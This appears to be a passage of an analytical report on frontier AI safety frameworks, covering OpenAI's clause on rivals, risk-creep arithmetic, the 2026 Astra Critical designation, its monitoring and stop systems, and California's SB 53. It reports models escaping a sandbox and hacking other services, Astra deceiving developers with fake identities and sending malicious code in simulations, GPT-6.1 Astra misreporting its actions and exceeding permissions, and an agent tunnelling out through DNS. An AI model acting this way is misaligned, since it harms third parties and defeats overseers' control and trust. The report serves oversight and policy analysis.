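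This difference is smaller than it sounds because, as Mowshowitz points out, the old version also allowed OpenAI to add safeguards until the remaining risk was acceptable. He still regrets the loss of the lower levels because they gave outsiders a scale for discussing how dangerous a model was before it reached High.

OpenAI also removed persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, from the risks its framework tracks. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not qualify and said it would instead address it by restricting political uses of its products and investigating misuse.

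Mowshowitz objects that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to stop it, so the harm might be impossible to undo even if it built up slowly. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. OpenAI has since included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with AI laws. It calls its approach exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

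Some experts welcomed the revision's clearer categories and its attention to models that might evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see the framework updated, but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are trained further for a particular purpose. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their systems approached it.

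### How people received the clause

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure governed its decisions.

These criticisms are about OpenAI's motives more than the wording of the clause. Two critics who examined the wording were more favourable, although neither trusts OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks the clause provides good incentives if everyone can agree on what counts as dangerous. The first company to loosen its safeguards would gain less because its competitors could follow, and OpenAI would be drawing attention to that company's irresponsibility.

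The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the section good because it could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Its author does not trust the company to stay more protective than its rivals, but thinks a promise to say so publicly and share evidence is better than no promise.

### Similar wording at other developers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its six members' frameworks in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). The survey quotes wording from each framework that takes other developers' systems or existing tools into account. It does not cover xAI because xAI was not a member.

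| Developer | Wording in force in June 2025 | Possible effect of a careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it meets the four conditions |
| Anthropic | A rival will pass a threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may reconsider its required safeguards, but must stay more conservative than the rival and argue for regulation |
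| Google | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Google may not follow all of its own protocols |
| Meta | Looks for "net new" outcomes | A model may not count as dangerous if a rival's model already makes the same harm possible |
| Microsoft | Considers "the marginal capability uplift" | A model may count as adding less risk if similar models are freely downloadable |
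| Amazon | Help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | A model may count as adding less risk as public tools improve |

Anthropic could have loosened its safeguards earlier than OpenAI, because its exception also covered a rival that was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already developed or released the system.

Google's wording was looser than either. The company described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry and wrote that their "social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It could also lower its security level for a model that was no more capable than widely available ones, if those models had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This is a weak test for a rare catastrophe, because a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of contributing to one would probably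 go decades without doing so.

At Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, a rival's release could affect the threshold itself. If a careless company released a model that teaches novices to make a known biological weapon, OpenAI's next model with the same ability would still be rated High, because OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI would have to rely on the clause or on the Safety Advisory Group's general judgement to lower its safeguards in response. Meta compares its model with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, so it might conclude that its model makes nothing new possible. It would then not need to invoke an exception, and it might have nothing to announce.

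### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked such a clause. OpenAI had an obvious opportunity in 2026, when it first rated a model, Astra, as Critical, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports delays and stronger safeguards and does not cite rivals' conduct. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 instead of using the policy's exception.

The lack of announcements is better evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose clauses required them to make a public statement, than about companies that compare each new model with what is already available. Those companies could have accepted more risk because of a rival's release without describing it as an exception.

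OpenAI's clause may also change, because the company said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its Frontier Governance Framework has no clause on rivals, but OpenAI uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework.

### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds, given the risk that others' systems already pose. The argument for loosening safeguards on this basis runs as follows:

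1. The danger to the public comes from all the available AI systems together.
2. A rival has released a model that gives dangerous help and has weak safeguards.
3. A person whom OpenAI's safeguards turn away can use the rival's model instead.
4. OpenAI's safeguards therefore prevent less harm than they did before the rival's release.
5. They still have costs, such as delayed releases and refusals of legitimate requests.
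6. OpenAI can therefore loosen them with little added risk and some benefit.

The argument depends most on whether the rival's model is a good substitute. If it is much less capable than OpenAI's model, people seeking dangerous help would gain a lot from access to OpenAI's. Mowshowitz warns that a company could easily use the clause as an excuse then. Even two equally capable models may have different weaknesses, so a person who fails to get an answer from one might get it from the other.

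The argument is also much stronger for misuse than for a model that causes harm on its own. Someone trying to build a bomb who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. But if one company's model might escape human control, another company that takes the same risk adds to the total danger. OpenAI's clause nevertheless applies to all three kinds of capability OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

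### How small increases add up

The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which several models each add a little risk but together raise it considerably. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

In a hypothetical case, five developers have equally capable models. With strict safeguards, each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 0.5 per cent. Developer A then removes most of its safeguards, and its contribution rises to 1 percentage point. The other four each have a clause like OpenAI's and treat an increase as meaningful only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the existing risk. One after another, they loosen their safeguards, each raising its contribution from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points.

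| Event | Added risk (percentage points) | Increase over the existing total | New yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five use strict safeguards | | | 0.5% |
| A removes most of its safeguards | 0.9 | 180% | 1.4% |
| B loosens | 0.2 | 14% | 1.6% |
| C loosens | 0.2 | 13% | 1.8% |
| D loosens | 0.2 | 11% | 2.0% |
| E loosens | 0.2 | 10% | 2.2% |

B, C, D and E all stay within the 15 per cent limit and remain much more protective than A, but together they raise the yearly risk by more than half, from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. Each decision also makes the next easier to justify, because the same 0.2-point increase is a smaller share of a larger total.

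The NRC's risk calculation at Davis-Besse had a similar weakness, because it started from zero on 1 January and ignored the earlier months.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. B's extra 0.2 points would be a 40 per cent increase over the original 0.5 per cent, so B could not loosen at all. The four developers could instead share one allowance of 15 per cent of the 1.4 per cent total, or 0.21 points, which is enough for only one of them to loosen. But someone would have to track the allowance and decide who may use it.

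The result also depends on each developer adding 0.2 points. If almost everyone whom B, C, D and E turn away would use A's model instead, each might add only 0.01 points by loosening its safeguards. The total would then rise only from 1.4 to 1.44 per cent, and the marginal-risk argument would be sound.

Developers cannot reliably tell these two cases apart. The Frontier Model Forum notes that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers that exist often come from experts rather than historical data. A developer that wants to loosen its safeguards can choose the lower estimate in good faith, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI both makes the assessment and decides whether it is good enough.

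### The case for having a clause

The main defence of these clauses is that one company's restraint may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic also gave this reason for its 2026 rewrite. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a standard fixed at one date could put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers might be unable to keep to it without common standards.

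This defence is stronger at Critical than at High. A company that lacks the safeguards for a High model has to delay releasing it, but can continue its research if its security is good enough. At Critical, the company may have to stop development, and so could fall behind in research as well as sales. But wrongly judging the added risk to be small would also do the most damage at Critical.

Competitive pressure can also be a reason for stricter planning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the pressure to put speed before safety as one reason AI developers may need to act earlier than traditional industries, which improved safety gradually by learning from accidents. A company that expects this pressure has a greater need for a rule it cannot easily relax. Mowshowitz argues that a rival's recklessness does not make recklessness a good idea for OpenAI, and that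 keeping its precautions would probably be in its own interest.

A second defence is that a stated condition is more honest than a silent breach. A clause gives a company under severe pressure a legitimate way to say that it is lowering its safeguards and why, when it might otherwise keep an absolute promise on paper and quietly interpret it loosely. Karnofsky proposed an escape clause for similar situations in 2024. OpenAI's version is valuable largely because it requires public acknowledgement.

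However, OpenAI can loosen its rules more easily by amending the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. An amendment does not require OpenAI to show that a rival has been careless or that its own safeguards would remain stronger. The clause therefore makes OpenAI more honest with the public only if OpenAI chooses to use it instead of an amendment, which would require less proof.

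### Promises that tighten when rivals tighten

A developer could also make the opposite promise, to adopt stricter safeguards if its rivals do. If a new safeguard delayed every release by three months, a company that adopted it alone would fall three months behind. If all the leading companies adopted it, they would keep their relative positions and the public would benefit. A company that would refuse to adopt the safeguard alone might therefore sincerely agree to adopt it if the others did. Anthropic's promise in Appendix A to match competitors that can all show their risks are contained is partly this kind of promise.

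The wording has to avoid a deadlock. If two companies each promise to tighten their safeguards after the other has done so, both can keep their promises forever by doing nothing. They could instead sign the same commitment and have it take effect for everyone on a set date, once an agreed number of companies have joined. A single company can block the agreement if every company has to join, but if some can stay out, the members have to accept that outsiders may gain an advantage.

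The Frontier Model Forum suggests a more modest version, in which developers commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to judge what that baseline is. If the baseline is the industry average, companies below it have to improve, which raises the average, but if it is the weakest company's standard, nobody has to improve.

OpenAI began arguing publicly for industry-wide limits on AI development in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. Companies can compare scores if they test their models on the same text in the same way. But perplexity measures general progress and would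 not by itself show whether a model can help make a weapon.

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. The 2025 clause instead lets a developer relax its safeguards because of evidence that someone else is careless.

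OpenAI proposed shared safety checks because of the same competitive problem that led it to write the clause. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, and that under common rules each developer would know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

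Those details will be hard to settle. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to slow AI development, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it together. A shared promise also needs more checking than OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI needs to find only one careless rival to use the clause but has to know that all the other members are keeping a shared promise before relying on it.

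## OpenAI's Astra, 2026: a model reaches the highest threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached Critical, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The company had promised in April 2025 to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused part of its work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model in September with limits on its hacking abilities. At the end of that month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did poorly on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want).

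### What the framework required at Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

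OpenAI lists its response to each threshold in a table. A High model requires security controls, protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, the only instruction is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

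The table therefore does call for a halt, but OpenAI controls when the halt ends, because it can specify a standard as quickly as it likes without outside approval. OpenAI also did not define "development". Read literally, the word covers safety training and testing, the work most likely to make a dangerous model less dangerous.

The framework is vaguer about a model that may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross the threshold, and to add safeguards during development if it forecast that a model would reach Critical. It did not say whether doubt alone required a halt. Anthropic's October 2024 policy was clearer, because a model counted as having crossed a threshold unless Anthropic could show it was below it.

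OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### 7 August: Critical capability not ruled out

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity.

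OpenAI said it was introducing stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It paused "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" those controls, but other work on Astra could continue. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, where the model takes a series of actions by itself. The monitors read Astra's written reasoning and can call in staff to interrupt the model.

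OpenAI disclosed this quickly, although it could have waited for a firm result. But the company had put a condition on each activity, whereas the framework's table refers to halting development.

### What stopped in August and what continued

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already tightening its security because its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI described the resulting training pauses together with the new restrictions on Astra. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. The table also includes what the company added on 1 September.

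| Work | What OpenAI did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Stopped it immediately after the July incident | Restored code execution in a limited form "fairly quickly", then reviewed each job |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Paused it after the incident | Two weeks |
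| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | Apparently until 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Paused it from 7 August | Until each job met them; a significant number had not by 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Smaller-scale training and tests, other research, work on customer products | Continued | |

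OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused great expense and delay to its frontier research. Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", Forkast reported.

The two-week pause is weak evidence that the Critical threshold worked, because OpenAI later explained that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its systems. The framework does not require a two-week pause after such an incident, so the length was a matter of judgement. The finding about Astra contributed more directly to the security conditions of 7 August than to the pause. OpenAI paused its largest run for longer because it wanted more evidence that the model would behave and that the training environment was secure.

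OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. OpenAI estimated that this added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It said it would not charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The article also reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

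One rule in the new system closely resembles a reactor's completion time. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a time limit and an instruction to stop when people are unsure, all more exactly than OpenAI had in the framework's Critical row.

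### 1 September: the designation

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, making it the first model the company had designated at that level. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included some of those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this second test, and used two flaws that had been unknown until it found them.

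Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that gained control outside the browser's sandbox when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but these examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High by arguing that the model had not yet been shown to defeat many. Despite this doubt, it chose the stricter classification, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. The written threshold described the capability to look for, but OpenAI still had to judge whether it had seen enough evidence.

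In the same announcement, OpenAI said it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The framework gives no numerical standard for sufficiency. The company's evidence covered misuse by people and actions the model might take without permission.

To reduce misuse, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, to 8.5 per cent. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore depended heavily on its other protections, including classifiers and closer monitoring of accounts it considered risky.

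OpenAI tested Astra's conduct by giving it very hard or impossible hacking exercises and leaving a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never tried it, and OpenAI called the model its most aligned to date.

A result of zero is encouraging, but its value depends on the number of tests. After 100 independent tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. Even a much lower rate would matter at OpenAI's scale. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, about ten of those agents would misbehave.

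Outside testers soon found worse behaviour in different conditions. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the released Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes some of these attacks, in which the model created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent malicious code to open-source projects.

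Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, still found the result concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI had modelled its own test on the July incident, but a model can learn not to repeat one kind of misconduct and still engage in another. The institute's finding therefore weakens the case that Astra's alignment was good enough to rely on.

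### The release and its terms

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people defending computer systems. Everyone else would get Astra with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI warned could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If the monitor stopped a task in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user might be able to review the action and continue, but if it stopped a task in software connected directly to the model, the task would end.

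Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no release date on 1 September. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month. The launch therefore came within eight weeks of OpenAI's first warning that Astra might be Critical.

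### Did OpenAI halt development?

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If the duty began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out Critical capability, OpenAI did not follow the table literally unless it had already specified an adequate standard. On 18 August, OpenAI said that some Astra training and testing met the new requirements but many other jobs remained paused.

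OpenAI could argue that it had specified stricter controls by 7 August, and that this ended the duty to halt almost as soon as it began. It could also argue that the duty began only with the formal designation on 1 September, when the safeguards were already in place. The wording allows either argument. But a halt that can end on the day it begins gives outsiders little assurance, especially when the company alone decides whether its new standard is good enough.

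OpenAI did not quote the instruction to halt in any of the three posts or explain how it had complied. It described many safeguards but did not set a standard for them to meet, such as how long an isolated environment must withstand attack before Astra may train in it. The 2025 framework has a long appendix of security practices for High models but no equivalent for Critical ones.

There was a good case for pausing only some work. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out how dangerous it was and whether the safeguards worked, and it moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. A complete halt would have delayed that research. The case for continuing training that mainly makes a model more capable is weaker. OpenAI was also relying on better isolation only weeks after its models had escaped from an isolated environment, and it judged for itself which jobs were secure enough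 to continue.

OpenAI also did not identify who made the decisions. In all three posts, it wrote only that "we" had decided, without mentioning the Safety Advisory Group or the board. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the advisory group recommended a longer pause or a later release. At Davis-Besse, the public eventually learned that the NRC's technical reviewers had voted to issue the shutdown order and that managers had outvoted them.

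### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had cancelled the release. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision that day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

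The Preparedness Framework covers failures of this kind. It requires OpenAI to consider harm that a model at High or Critical might cause by itself. One way OpenAI can show that this risk is low is by showing that the model consistently follows instructions, and the framework lists lying to a user as an example of evidence against that. But it sets no pass mark, and Kanchwala (2026) points out in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the press reports did not identify the two tests. The "bar" may have been a score that OpenAI fixed in advance, or a judgement that its staff made after seeing the results.

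Jain's comparison with the predecessor suggests that a new model should be no less trustworthy than the one it replaces. This standard would at least prevent a steady decline in trustworthiness, but it would not ensure safety if the earlier model was already untrustworthy. The AI Security Institute published worrying findings about the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day that OpenAI shelved the successor.

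The decision tested OpenAI's restraint more than the release of Opus 4 had tested Anthropic's, because Anthropic had its safeguards ready and did not have to withhold anything. OpenAI gave up a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects people to accuse OpenAI of seeking publicity, but thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. He also points out that investors had begun to react badly to safety concerns.

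Other factors also limited what OpenAI lost by holding the model back. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI said it would use the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap after the planned October launch was at most two months. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product. The decision would be harder if customers liked the model and it did badly only on a safety test.

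Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He cites the company's repeated failures to contain its models and its delay in telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He also doubts that every competitor would make the same choice, since a company that is behind has a strong incentive to release its newest model. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

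### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

A real incident soon tested the 30-minute rule for security alerts. On 20 September, an agent training on a task that involved searching for information found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that.

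The detection met the target OpenAI had announced in August of issuing an alert within 30 minutes. The response took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed for ruling out a false alarm. That limit applied only to alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. An agent reaching the internet from a restricted training environment seems to fit that description, and if the teams classed it that way, they exceeded the limit by about two hours.

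OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Kanchwala describes a narrower halt that affected only training tasks using external tools. In either version, the company stopped a large amount of valuable work over an incident in which the agent's internet access had been limited. This was again a judgement, and it went much further than the August rule, which covered only the suspicious activity itself.

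In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster way to carry out such decisions. A central system tracks every research job in which a model is producing output, and it stops the output within 35 seconds once someone decides to intervene. Because the system acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, researchers do not need to build a stop button into each experiment. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the remaining delay, which arises because the infrastructure briefly stores each job's permission to run.

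Control Room can shorten only the delay that follows a decision to stop. If staff spend two hours deciding whether an alert is serious, a 35-second stop saves little time. OpenAI has largely removed the delay in deciding for one kind of event. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they automatically stop the job and page the security staff. A condition written in advance triggers the stop directly, much as high pressure in a reactor makes the control rods drop.

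OpenAI also designed the system to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. The reactor template similarly requires a shutdown if every required leak detector fails. Stopping by default is a strict rule for a developer to impose on itself, because a fault in Control Room could interrupt research that is going well.

Both rules are narrower than the Critical threshold. They stop a particular job because of something the model has done or because OpenAI has lost control of it, but they do not determine whether the company should train a more dangerous model.

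### The framework still to be rewritten

On 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, but it does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework concerns its legal duties and does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was therefore still using the April 2025 version when it designated a model Critical, released it and shelved its successor, although it had expected to update the framework first.

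OpenAI's later posts suggest the new framework could be stricter in some ways. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably in AI models, but said it was working on a framework to put the practice into writing.

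OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The 2025 framework already required tests before release, but it covered the research stage, when the July and September incidents happened, in much less detail.

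The new version could also loosen the duty to halt, which mattered most in August. If OpenAI makes what it did with Astra the rule, work will be allowed to continue wherever the company judges that a particular job meets its security controls. That would be more practical and easier to apply to each experiment. But it would also remove the framework's only instruction to halt development of a whole model, unless OpenAI sets a standard of safety evidence that a training run can fail and gives someone other than its chief executive the power to enforce it.

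## Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

A California law called SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state attorney general sue a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it without permission, and SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress and Anthropic's chief executive proposed federal laws that would give officials that power.

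### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on large frontier developers. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages.

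Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The duty to comply makes the company's commitments in the framework legally binding. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. SB 53 sets no capability thresholds of its own, so two companies with equally dangerous models can have different duties, and the one with the vaguer framework has less to comply with.

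The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers can disregard the risk from information their model provides if it is publicly available elsewhere, but not if the only other source is another AI model. This partly rules out the marginal-risk argument, because a company cannot claim that its model's weapons advice poses no catastrophic risk merely because a rival's model gives the same advice.

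When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in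 July 2026 and hacked other companies, the breach may not have met any of these definitions.

The public will learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the information in it will be anonymized and aggregated.

### Penalties and who can sue

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of these duties. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Violations include failing to follow the framework, failing to report an incident and making a misleading statement about compliance.

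The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for SB 53's strictest duties, takes in that much in about 18 hours. One with $50 billion takes it in in less than 11 minutes. The total could be higher if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, but the text is unclear on this. A lawsuit could also damage a company's reputation or reveal embarrassing documents.

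California's attorney general has no equivalent of the inspectors whom the NRC stations at reactors, so the state depends heavily on company reports and on employees to learn of breaches. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### May a developer lawfully weaken a threshold?

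The text of SB 53 does not forbid a developer from weakening its framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

Suppose a company's framework forbids releasing a model that can help novices make a biological weapon until certain classifiers work. On 1 March, the company finds that its new model has this ability and that the classifiers are not ready. If it releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty. It could instead adopt a new version of the framework on 2 March that restricts only models that can help experts, release the model on 3 March, and publish the change by 1 April.

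The attorney general could object that a developer must follow its published framework until it publishes another. That reading fits a law about transparency, but the text does not clearly require it. Even if a court accepted it, the developer would only have to publish the new version before releasing the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter, because the company promised to publish changes before they took effect.

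SB 53 limits what a company can say about a change. A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could be breaking the law if it claimed that new evidence had led it to raise a threshold when the real reason was that its safeguards were late. Proving this would probably require internal documents. Nothing in the text suggests that a later amendment excuses an earlier breach.

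SB 53 therefore makes it riskier for a company to ignore its framework but only slightly harder to rewrite it. This gives companies a reason to amend an inconvenient rule openly, which at least lets the public see what has changed. It also gives them a reason to avoid precise promises.

Banning developers from ever weakening their frameworks would lock in badly chosen thresholds and discourage companies from writing strict ones. A regulator could approve good changes and refuse bad ones, but it would need enough expertise to tell them apart.

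*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), explains why California chose a lighter approach. Acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safeguards and lets public bodies check their claims, which is meant to produce evidence for later rules. The report calls the law a critical first step and says California still needs better evaluation and more information about serious incidents. That is a reasonable defence of SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks, but it does not make the law a dependable way to stop a dangerous model.

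### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company can also choose which promises to put in the framework it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet SB 53 and European requirements. It left practices that go beyond the law in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

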